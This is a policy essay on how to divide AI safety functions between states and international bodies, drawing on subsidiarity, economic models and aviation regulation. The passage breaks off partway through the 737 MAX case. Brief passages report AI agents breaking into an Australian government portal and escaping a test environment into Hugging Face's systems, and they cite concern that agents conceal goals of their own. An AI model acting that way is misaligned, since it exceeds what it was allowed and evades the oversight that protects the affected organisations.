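# Assigning AI safety functions between national and international institutions

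## The safety tasks and the bodies that now perform them

Making advanced AI safe takes several tasks, and states can do each one alone, in groups or through an international body. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks with little human help) belonging to OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of the Australian health department. Australian agencies missed it, and the government learned of the breach on 10 September from an email that OpenAI sent to a department's generic address, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). It is still unclear whether Australia, OpenAI or the United States, where OpenAI is based, was responsible for detecting the agent, stopping it and repairing the damage.

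Cases like this are difficult because few states have legal power over frontier developers, the organisations that build AI models at or near the highest capability then available, while almost any state can be affected. A host state is one with legal authority over a developer or its main data centres. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Other states have to rely on the choices of those two governments and their companies, or find a way to share the safety work.

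### Six functions

The work divides into six functions, which are easiest to keep apart by what goes into each and what comes out.

Testing a model requires enough access to probe it, and produces evidence of what the model can do (find and exploit software flaws, for example) and how well its safeguards hold up. A government body that does this work is an AI safety institute, whatever its official name. Licensing is the separate task of using this evidence, along with the developer's own plans and documents, to make a legally binding decision about whether the developer may train or release the model, and on what conditions, if any. A state can test without licensing, as the United States does. It could also license without testing, though that would be less sensible.

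Compute oversight comes earlier in the process and concerns hardware. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Oversight bodies use records of chip sales, data-centre capacity and large training runs to identify who could build a frontier model, and this sometimes leads to a refusal to supply them with hardware.

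Red lines are prohibitions meant to hold whatever the benefits of crossing them. Setting one requires a judgement, partly scientific and largely political, about which uses or behaviours of AI nobody should permit. The result is a rule, for example that no system may copy itself onto other machines without permission. Such a rule is of little use if nobody can tell who is breaking it. Verification establishes whether a party is keeping its promise, using means such as inspections, logs, and chips that can attest to what they have run. This is harder when the party is another state than when it is a company.

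Incident response begins with an alarm or a report that an AI system has caused serious harm or come close to it. By the end, the system should be contained, the damage repaired and anyone else at risk warned.

### The ladder of levels

Each function can sit at any of five levels.

1. One state acts alone, under its own law, on the developers and data centres within its reach.
2. States recognise each other's work. Each keeps its own rules but accepts the other's tests or approvals as if they were its own.
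3. A few states act together. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains for chips and critical minerals, had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026.
4. A universal organisation, open to every state, sets standards that its members then apply at home. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, does this for telecommunications and has begun work on AI benchmarks.
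5. An international body inspects or decides, and states have agreed in advance to put up with the result. AI has no such body.

Most of the political difficulty arises at the fifth level, which requires delegation, a state's grant of authority to an international body to act on its behalf. The ladder puts the number of participating states and the amount of authority they delegate on one scale, though the two can vary independently. A joint inspectorate set up by three states could have real powers, while a forum of all 193 UN members could have none. The European Union also fits the ladder badly. Its 27 members have already delegated a good deal of their AI law to common institutions, so this group of states looks like a single regulator to a developer.

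Governments are working at several scales at once rather than moving from one to the next. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026), which reviewed the UN's high-level meetings of September 2026, described movement at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's universal processes.

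Different levels can also share a single function, with one writing a rule and another enforcing it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has proposed a common list of what an AI incident report should contain, but lets each country adapt the list to its own policies. For technical standards, an international committee writes the drafts, national standards bodies adopt them, often word for word, and national schemes certify against them. Federal states also have to decide how to divide functions between levels. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override the AI laws of individual American states. In September 2026 the draft was under negotiation and was not law.

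### Who does what in December 2026

The table draws mainly on Tanner and colleagues and on the World Internet Conference's survey of national arrangements, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). A dash means that these sources do not name a body performing the task, though one may exist.

| Function | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
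| Testing | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by voluntary agreement with five developers | Security assessments under the rules for generative AI services | AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models | AI Security Institute | None; the Scientific Panel reviews existing research |
| Licensing | None at federal level | Filing requirement for some public services | No licence, but the Commission can restrict a model | – | None |
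| Compute oversight | Export controls on chips; Pax Silica | – | Developers notify the Commission of very large training runs | – | None |
| Red lines | – | Bans on certain generated content | Short list of banned practices in the AI Act | – | Discussion only |
| Verification | – | – | Commission checks developers, not other states | – | None |
| Incident response | Treasury clearinghouse for software flaws; incident deal with China | Incident deal with the United States | Developers of the largest models report serious incidents | – | None; the Panel may study incidents afterwards |

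Verification between states is the emptiest row, and the American column is less settled than it looks. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order disclaims any licensing regime and puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in the lead. The only testing purpose it gives for the 30 days is to determine whether a model falls under the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has separate agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Tanner and colleagues could not establish whether the two arrangements will connect. The White House completed the details of its framework in August but had not published them as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House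 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A foreign government that wanted to rely on American tests would have trouble finding out what those tests involve.

Two other arrangements do not fit in the columns. Several countries' AI safety institutes run joint tests through an international network. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and whose stated aims include safe and fair AI development. It could eventually occupy the fourth rung, but with 29 signatories it is far from universal.

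### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

UN bodies perform almost none of these tasks, by design. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their powers.

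The Panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. They synthesise and analyse existing research in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can publish shorter briefs as they see fit. The mandate does not empower them to test models or demand records from developers. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, have interpreted "non-prescriptive" strictly and declined to make any policy recommendations in the first report, arguing that this would politicise the evidence.

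In exchange, the Panel has independence and some speed. Its secretariat does not direct the science, and its findings need no approval from the UN, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. In July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel published a brief by 21 September. In the accompanying statement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the Panel attributed the breach first to neglect of basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It added that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. No government or company has any duty to act on this diagnosis.

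The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, and its two co-chairs write a summary at the end. Participants may discuss safety, human rights, open models, the compatibility of national rules, and the shortage of skills and computing power in poorer countries, but they cannot adopt rules. The closest the Dialogue comes to negotiation is that the co-chairs of the second session are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities and feed the result into a wider review of the UN's digital policy.

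The first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. All member states could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs observed emerging convergence: AI holds promise for development, divides in infrastructure and skills persist, human rights and children need protection, and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few delegations would probably object to any of these points, and none of the points assigns a task to anyone.

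In the consultations before the Dialogue, which drew over 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups put safety first. A forum in which every state has a seat will tend to work on what most states want from AI, and many of them want access to it. This is an obstacle to moving safety functions up to the UN, as is the United States' outright rejection of global AI governance. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* judges that the US rejection alone greatly reduces the Dialogue's near-term relevance.

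The second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It is undecided whether either body will continue after that. The General Assembly may take up the question at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the creation of both bodies, describes that review as the only point at which governments could give them more authority. However, any member state may propose a new resolution at any time. In the same article, Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that national governments should do whatever they can themselves and that the UN should focus on problems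 that cross borders, for example by detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

### What national governments can and cannot yet do

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, tried to measure how much national governments can provide. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the programme behind the survey, which appeared in November 2026. In a desk review with a cut-off of 31 August 2026, the team searched public documents from 24 countries for 130 specific facts, such as whether the law requires anyone to report AI incidents, and answered yes or no to each. It used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 capacities. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements". The team gave no country an overall score or rank.

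Countries are more likely to have stable arrangements for setting rules and coordinating agencies than for work that deals directly with AI models. About two-thirds have them for setting and updating AI standards, and more than half have them for laws and policies and for coordination between agencies. Fewer than 40% have them for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and related tests of whole systems, and about one-fifth have them for deployment controls, which include licensing, filing and the power to suspend a system.

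Even the testing figure probably overstates what governments do, because the survey covers a country's companies and universities as well as its state. A developer that publishes the results of its own red teaming improves its host country's standing. But the survey counts only rules and channels that explicitly mention AI, so a country with a capable general cybersecurity agency gets no credit for its general rules.

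Countries are particularly weak on incidents. Around 40% have stable arrangements for emergency response and recovery, but only about a quarter have them for reporting incidents and near misses. More than half participate in international mechanisms on an established basis, while fewer than 30% have routine ways to notify other countries of a risk or to hold joint exercises. About two-thirds are in the top tiers for monitoring, but that heading covers assigned responsibilities, risk inventories, periodic reports and public warnings. A country could have all of these and still fail to notice an agent inside its own servers. Auditing system activity and detecting anomalies, which might have caught the intruder in Australia, fall under a separate heading that is among the lowest in the survey.

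The survey barely covers some of the six functions. None of its 22 capacities concerns compute, and red lines enter only indirectly, through bans on particular products. On verification, more than 40% of countries have stable arrangements for independent review of companies and their systems, but the survey does not measure whether one state could check on another.

Richer countries are better prepared overall. The eight upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are about equally prepared, and both groups are much less prepared than the thirteen high-income countries. Three countries are too few to say much about the poorer half of the world. The team also chose its 24 countries partly because public information about them was available, so states with little to publish are probably under-represented.

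## Tests for deciding which level should perform a task

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task should stay at the lowest level able to do it adequately, and move up only where the higher level would do it better. Weak national capacity alone therefore does not justify moving a task to an international body, which might do it worse. The European Union has written a version of this principle into its treaties, and economists have a test that weighs much the same things, though neither was designed with AI in mind.

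### The legal test

Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the Union may act in areas where it does not have exclusive power only if two conditions are met. The first is that the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the objective themselves, through central, regional or local government. The second is that the Union can achieve it better because of the action's "scale or effects". The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* calls the first condition necessity and the second added value.

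A task should move to the international level only if national governments cannot do it well enough (necessity) and an international body would do it better (added value). Suppose a central agency would write slightly better rules than national governments do for software that sorts job applications. If the national rules are good enough, the task fails the necessity test and stays at the national level, however good the agency is. Now suppose a small country cannot tell whether a frontier model conceals its goals. The task easily passes the necessity test, but it fails the added-value test if a UN testing body would lack access to the model or engineers able to probe it. In that case, neither level can do the task yet, and somebody has to build the capacity before it makes much sense to argue about where to put it. Proposals for global AI bodies tend to omit the added-value test.

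Part of a task can also move to a higher level while the rest stays where it is. Article 5(4) adds that Union action must be proportionate, meaning its content and form must not exceed what the objective needs. If the problem with AI incident reports is that each country asks for different information, a common form would fix it, and an international inspectorate would be excessive. The EU's AI law takes a similar approach by dividing enforcement between the Commission, which handles general-purpose models, and national authorities, which handle most other systems.

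As of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice had never struck down a measure for breaching the principle of subsidiarity. It mostly asks whether lawmakers gave adequate reasons for thinking the Union would do better than its member states. National parliaments also have eight weeks to object to a draft law on subsidiarity grounds. If the objections carry a third of the parliaments' votes (a "yellow card"), the institution that drafted the law must review it, but may keep the draft if it gives reasons. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts 577 checks and opinions from parliaments since 2009 and three yellow cards. One yellow card led to the withdrawal of a proposal, one led to a scheme that 20 states joined without the others, and one had no effect. In practice, institutions have to defend their proposals in terms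 of subsidiarity, and politicians judge the arguments.

### The economic test

The treaty gives no way to measure "better". The economist Wallace Oates offered one in 1972, in work on how governments within one country should divide public services. His decentralisation theorem concerns a service that costs the same whichever government provides it and benefits only local people. Local governments that each choose how much of the service to provide do at least as well as a central government that sets one amount for all, because a uniform amount is too much for some places and too little for others. Spillovers, the costs or benefits that one place's choice imposes on people elsewhere, complicate this. A local government tends to ignore them and so provides too little of a service that benefits outsiders. The right level of government then depends on whether uniform rules or ignored spillovers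 would cause the larger loss.

A two-state model, devised here as an illustration and not taken from Oates, puts numbers on the comparison. The states choose how much care their AI developers must take, q₁ and q₂. Each unit of care in state i is worth bᵢ to its own people and s to people in the other state. Care costs qᵢ²/2, so every extra unit costs more than the last. State i therefore gains

bᵢqᵢ + s·qⱼ − qᵢ²/2.

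A state that decides alone adds care until the next unit costs as much as its own people gain from it, so it chooses qᵢ = bᵢ and ignores the spillover s. The best single rule for both states is q = b̄ + s, where b̄ is the average of b₁ and b₂. This rule counts the spillover but ignores the difference between the states. Total net benefit is higher under the uniform rule than under separate choice by s² − d², where d is half the gap between b₁ and b₂, so the uniform rule is better exactly when s is larger than d.

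With b₁ = 6 and b₂ = 4, half the gap is 1, and the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Total when s = 0.5 | Total when s = 3 | State 1 when s = 3 | State 2 when s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate choice, qᵢ = bᵢ | 31 | 56 | 30 | 26 |
| One uniform rule, q = b̄ + s | 30.25 | 64 | 40 | 24 |
| Coordinated but different levels, qᵢ = bᵢ + s | 31.25 | 65 | 34.5 | 30.5 |

A uniform rule does slightly more harm than good when the spillover is small. When the spillover is large, the rule adds 8 to the total but leaves state 2 worse off than it was alone (24 against 26), so state 2 would refuse to join unless state 1 paid it. The third arrangement does best in both cases, which supports shared aims with national variation. Each state takes account of the harm it does abroad but still sets a level that suits it, and at s = 3 both gain.

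*International Unions* (Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, 2005) reaches a similar result with a much fuller model of countries deciding whether to form a union. Uniform policy makes the union smaller, can keep new members out and leads it to centralise too much. Flexible rules reduce all three problems.

The two-state model is a simplification. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (Koethenbuerger, 2008) shows that larger spillovers can weaken the case for centralising where decentralised governments already spend more on the service than a central one would. Costs may also differ between levels. People who can test frontier models are scarce, so one shared team might be cheaper than twenty national ones even if no harm crossed borders.

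For AI the bigger difficulty is that nobody knows s. A government that puts it at 0.5 and a government that puts it at 3 will disagree about international oversight even if they agree on everything else. Much of the dispute is probably about how much damage a badly overseen model could do abroad, and better evidence could narrow that disagreement.

### How efforts combine

The model adds one state's care to the other's, but many safety tasks do not work that way. The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it helped to pay for them, by how countries' efforts combine. Three kinds matter most here.

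With a combined-effort good, such as cuts in greenhouse gases, the total counts, so each country is tempted to leave the work to others. With a single-best-effort good, only the largest contribution counts. If one country deflects an asteroid, the rest are safe, so countries only need to agree on who does it and who pays. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets the lowest level that anyone supplies. Smallpox eradication depended on the last country to stop transmission, and extra effort in countries already free of the disease could not make up for continued transmission elsewhere.

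The table applies these categories to the six AI functions. The placing is a matter of judgement and is not Barrett's.

| Function | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Single best effort for methods and results, weakest link for coverage | One sound test can serve every country that trusts the tester, but it says nothing about a model that nobody tested |
| Licensing | Weakest link | A developer refused in one state may be able to release the same model from another |
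| Compute oversight | Weakest link among a few suppliers | One supplier that sells to anybody undoes the restraint of the rest |
| Red lines | Weakest link | A ban protects people only as far as the least careful state with capable developers observes it |
| Verification | Single best effort for methods, weakest link for coverage | One team can invent a reliable chip log, but a cheat will use the site that nobody inspects |
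| Incident response | Combined effort for detection, single best effort for fixes, weakest link for containment | More watchers catch more intrusions and one patch can serve everyone, but an agent can survive on the servers of whoever does least |

Most functions therefore split into parts that can be assigned to different levels. One capable state, or a few, can develop the methods and share them freely, but coverage requires every state that hosts the relevant developers or machines to take part, which gets harder as the number of those states grows. The third arrangement in the two-state model also needs a limit, because where the weakest link determines the outcome, national variation is harmless only above a common minimum standard.

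### Four reasons to internationalise

*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) develops an AI-specific test, scoring nine policy areas on four factors that give states a reason to govern together.

The first factor, cross-border externalities, is the same as the spillovers in the economic test. Another is uneven governance capacity, which means that some states cannot do the work and other states suffer as a result. Interoperability is the ability of national rules to work together. *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols* (2026) points out that without it, one jurisdiction may class an AI system as low risk while another classes it as high risk, so the developer pays for two assessments. The paper proposes a shared, machine-readable way of describing risks, with each jurisdiction keeping its own law on top. It also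 warns that such standards can shut out small firms and poorer countries unless they are open and cheap to adopt.

The remaining factor is regulatory arbitrage, in which a company moves an activity to escape strict rules. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares it to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Arbitrage makes separate choice worse than the two-state model suggests. In the model, a state that demands more care gets it. If developers can leave, the state may lose them and still face the risk from abroad. A government that expects this may never pass the rule. Moving is hard for a company tied to huge data centres and easier for one that only rents computing power, so the problem varies widely from task to task. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, add that governments and companies have to weigh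 the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules. This trade-off may draw like-minded countries into clubs, but the stakes in AI are high enough to push many countries towards isolation instead.

Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from internationalising model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that provide computing power, and content provenance (ways of showing where a text or image came from). They found lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, the provenance of training data, bias mitigation and chip distribution.

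Most of these verdicts fit the economic test. Societies disagree about what makes an algorithm unfair, and the people it harms mostly live where it is used, so views differ widely between states and the spillover is small. A dangerous capability that testers miss can hurt people anywhere, so its spillover is large. But the nine areas do not include licensing, red lines or verification between states, the functions that would require governments to give up the most.

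The four factors also measure only the benefits of acting together. Dennis and colleagues accept that cooperation is complex and costly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, international coordination limits sovereignty, leaves less room for countries to try different rules and can mean long negotiations between governments that want different things. A high score is therefore good evidence of necessity but weaker evidence of added value, which depends on the body that would do the work.

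### The odd verdict on chips

Internationalising chip distribution would gain little, even though it seems like a task that should score highly. A model trained on advanced chips can harm people anywhere, and a buyer refused in one country can try a middleman in another.

Export controls on advanced chips plausibly do not need a global institution, because the states that control the supply can already act. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes the United States and its allies as having a chokehold on the manufacture of these chips. Manufacture is therefore a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny others access. These states can withhold exports from any country that refuses to oversee how people use the chips. Including 180 more governments would give each of them a say over exports and add little control. Some of those governments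 also want the opposite result. The United States restricts sales partly to stay ahead of China, an aim China does not share. By contrast, both countries would like to hear about an escaped AI agent.

A few careful states alone cannot oversee cloud companies that rent out chips, as they might oversee chip distribution, because a customer who faces strict checks in one country can rent from a provider in another. That would explain why Dennis and colleagues put oversight of computing providers among the strong cases for international governance and chip distribution among the weak ones.

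This reasoning applies only while the chokepoint lasts. *Governing Through the Cloud* says a supplier club's success depends on the United States and its partners keeping their lead, and expects that lasting oversight will eventually need some international agreement. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that American controls had limited China's access to chip-making equipment, but that China was investing more in its own advanced chips while American firms lost market share. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty instead. His Secure Chips Agreement would build on the export controls and work somewhat like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

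If China came to make a large share of the world's frontier-grade chips, a club without China would control less of the supply. Belfield's treaty would then look better but be harder to get, since its sponsors would have less to withhold. The verdict of Dennis and colleagues therefore seems right about a body open to every state but doubtful about a treaty among suppliers. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the study's partners, is consistent with that reading, since it suggests handling the lower-scoring areas nationally or with "less internationalisation".

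### What kind of body, and how many

If a task should move to the international level, an institution there has to take it on. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that an international effort might perform and groups them into four model institutions.

Two of the four would produce knowledge, so they are mostly single best efforts. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on risks and opportunities, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change. The UN's Scientific Panel, whose co-chair Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, now does much of this. An AI Safety Project, modelled on the European particle physics laboratory CERN, would give leading researchers the compute and models they need for safety work. A few rich states could pay for it. Ho and colleagues were less sure that developers would give it enough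 access to their models, or that drawing safety researchers away from those developers would be wise.

A third model, the Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or build advanced systems and share them with countries that lack them, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines. It could help safety by offering access as a reward to governments that accept common rules. But sharing these systems may be dangerous, because a powerful general-purpose system is also useful to attackers.

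The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would deal with the weakest links. It would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues describe several kinds of monitoring, each harder to agree on than the last. In the lightest, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In the next, an international body checks whether each state has adopted good rules and, sometimes, whether it enforces them. In the strictest, inspectors look for large data centres and examine them.

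Their mapping of functions to aims suggests when monitoring is worthwhile. It gives monitoring no role in harmonising regulation, a possible role in making development safe, and a definite role in managing rivalry between states. This seems right, because a state gains nothing by secretly departing from a common reporting format but might gain a lot by secretly skipping a safety test that slows down its developers.

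Incident response is not among the eight functions, although Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative could use its systems to repair security flaws and spot failures in deployed AI. After the breaches of 2026, this looks like the largest gap in the scheme, because a body that sets standards over several years is poorly suited to dealing with an agent that is already inside somebody's servers.

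One organisation could hold several of these roles, or each role could have its own organisation. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked to the history of trade and environmental treaties for guidance on this choice.

The paper's two main arguments for a single central body are that it has more political weight and that it can stop separate regimes from working against each other. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to amend the protocol to deal with them. A central body is also cheaper to take part in, since poorer states and civil society groups cannot send people to every meeting. Many small organisations would also have to compete for the same short supply of AI experts.

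But central bodies are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries needed 8 months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38%. Once they exist, central bodies can be brittle, because a company has only one regulator to capture and a failure affects the whole system. They also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, since strict rules keep states out and rules that every state will accept are weak. The Paris Agreement has few legal obligations partly because its negotiators wanted the United States to be able to join without a Senate vote.

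Forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them, can help or hinder action. Campaigners got a ban on landmines after they gave up on one slow forum and moved to another. Powerful states can also switch forums to keep an issue from being addressed.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that how institutions are designed matters more than how centralised they are, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they recommended watching whether the existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps. Those bodies have a poor record of filling gaps since 2020, as none yet verifies one state's AI commitments to another. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues still prefer to extend the present network in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), because they think only distributed governance can keep up with the technology.

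The choice between wide membership and demanding obligations is easier to make task by task. Sharing warnings about incidents requires little of each state and works best when every state takes part. Data centre inspections are far more demanding and mainly concern the states that have large data centres. A single organisation with one membership and one set of obligations would probably handle at least one of these tasks badly.

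### Who would apply the tests

Applying the EU's principle of subsidiarity worldwide may seem pointless, because nobody can assign a task to the level where it belongs. The principle works in the EU because member states have already given powers to common institutions, which propose laws, hear objections and answer to a court. No similar institutions exist globally. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) finds no central body with the capacity or authority to coordinate even the efforts to make national AI rules compatible.

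Part of this objection is easy to answer. The EU's own court barely enforces the principle, and governments negotiating a treaty can apply it themselves by asking whether each could do the task adequately alone and whether the proposed body would do it better. Some useful steps also need no shared authority. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international scale of AI risks modelled on the one that rates nuclear accidents. National regulators could use such a scale and still make every decision themselves.

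The rest of the objection stands, because an EU law passed by majority binds the states that voted against it, whereas a state that expects to lose from a treaty can stay out, as state 2 would under the uniform rule. An international body therefore passes the test of added value only if enough of the right states would join it, however well it is designed. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, judged ambitious new institutions to be out of step with geopolitical realities. Willing states can make reluctant ones more likely to join by paying them, or by reserving chips and models for members, but participation then depends on bargaining rather than on the principle.

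The lack of an arbiter also biases decisions toward leaving tasks with host states. A host state judges whether its own oversight is sufficient, and it mostly counts harm to its own people. In terms of the model, it sets q equal to b and leaves out s. Australia can complain that American oversight failed to protect its health department from an American company's agent, but no international body has the authority to rule that the oversight was insufficient and move the task elsewhere. Leaving tasks with host states does the most harm where the spillovers are largest.

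## How aviation, banking, nuclear and health regimes divide the work

Civil aviation, banking, nuclear energy and public health have managed for decades without a global arbiter. States agree on rules together and then apply them at home. The regimes differ mostly in whether anyone checks how a state applies the rules, and in what happens to the state if the result is bad.

### Aviation standards and the right to differ

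The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the technical standards for international flight, including those for airworthiness, pilots' licences, air traffic control and accident investigation. States certify aircraft and license pilots. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO (United Nations, 1948), an aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registers it. Other states must accept the certificate if the requirements behind it are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards, an arrangement known as mutual recognition.

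States may depart from the standards, but other states need not admit aircraft or pilots that fall short of them. Under Article 38, a state that cannot comply, or prefers its own rule, must notify ICAO at once (within 60 days if the gap comes from a new amendment), and ICAO passes the notice to every other member. If an aircraft or a pilot falls short of an international standard, the certificate must list the shortfalls, and the holder needs permission from each state it enters.

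The convention requires ICAO's governing council to report infractions to the member states, and to the full assembly if the offending state does not act. For half a century, ICAO had no regular way of finding infractions. Accidents rose through the late 1980s and 1990s, and in 1999 ICAO began to audit states. The auditors examine each government rather than its airlines. They ask whether it has the laws, inspectors, expertise and follow-up that safe flying needs, and mark each answer satisfactory or not. Anyone can look up a country's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* and compare it with the global average.

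By the end of 2024, ICAO had audited 187 states. ICAO (2025) put their average score at 67.71%, with 133 states at 60% or more. The average rose to 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's latest safety figures. The weakest technical field was accident investigation, at 56%. Among the general functions of a safety authority, states did worst at resolving known problems (57%), followed by surveillance and keeping enough qualified staff (both 63%). Auditors can declare a "significant safety concern" when they find an especially serious gap. Nine of these were open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

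ICAO audits states too rarely to keep their scores current. It carried out 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024. At that pace, a state would wait more than 15 years for its next one. Over the same three years, scores rose in 25 cases, by 11 points on average, and fell in 17, by 17 points on average. Serkan Simitcioglu, who helps run the audit programme, told ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) that ICAO needs to explore time limits on old results. States also postpone audits. In 2025, the programme recorded 20 activities and 7 postponements. Its auditors made 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. Under newer rules, ICAO can respond to a postponement by formally demanding documents and, if that fails, issuing a significant safety concern.

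It is hard to establish whether the audits save lives. In 2025 there were four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights, and ICAO gives the audits part of the credit for the long decline in accidents since 1999. It compares the actual number of accidents with a projection from older accident rates, but this cannot separate the effect of the audits from that of other improvements airlines, manufacturers and governments made over those years.

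A parallel programme audits protection against attacks on aviation. States asked to postpone about 30% of these audits from 2022 to 2024. ICAO posts the serious findings on a secure portal rather than publicly, presumably because a list of badly guarded airports would help attackers. An AI regime would face the same difficulty with findings about models that can break into computer systems, so ICAO's practice of publishing scores from its other audits may be harder to copy than it looks.

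### American routes as a penalty

ICAO can embarrass a state but cannot stop its airlines from flying. The United States can at least stop them from flying to American airports. Its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assesses other countries' aviation authorities against ICAO's standards. FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* lists the same eight elements of oversight that ICAO uses. Like ICAO, the FAA assesses countries rather than individual airlines.

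A country that fails the FAA's safety assessment gets a Category 2 rating. Under the agency's *IASA Results Definitions*, its airlines may keep their existing US routes, with closer surveillance, but may not expand them. Airlines without US routes cannot start any unless they hire aircraft and crew from a carrier in good standing.

Thailand received this rating in 2015 because of a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods. It resolved ICAO's significant safety concern in 2017 and hoped to regain the top American rating by 2018, but the FAA restored it only in April 2025 (Shepardson, 2025, *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating*). Mexico regained its top rating in a little over two years. *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (FAA, 2023) describes repeated visits by American experts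 to help fix the problems. Both governments had something definite to gain from fixing them, but Thailand's ten years suggest that even a strong incentive works slowly when a state has to hire and train inspectors.

The penalty only affects countries that want access to the American market. In 2013 the FAA dropped from its list countries whose airlines had neither flown to the United States nor shared flights with American carriers for four years. The penalty also belongs to one government and is outside ICAO's control, so ICAO's clearance of Thailand in 2017 did not oblige the FAA to do the same.

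### When the certifying state is wrong

Aviation regulators also rely on each other's approval of new designs. The country that builds an aircraft certifies it, and others normally trust the result, often under bilateral agreements that limit repeated work. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case in which this reliance failed.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. Its flight controls included a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down automatically and relied on data from a single sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

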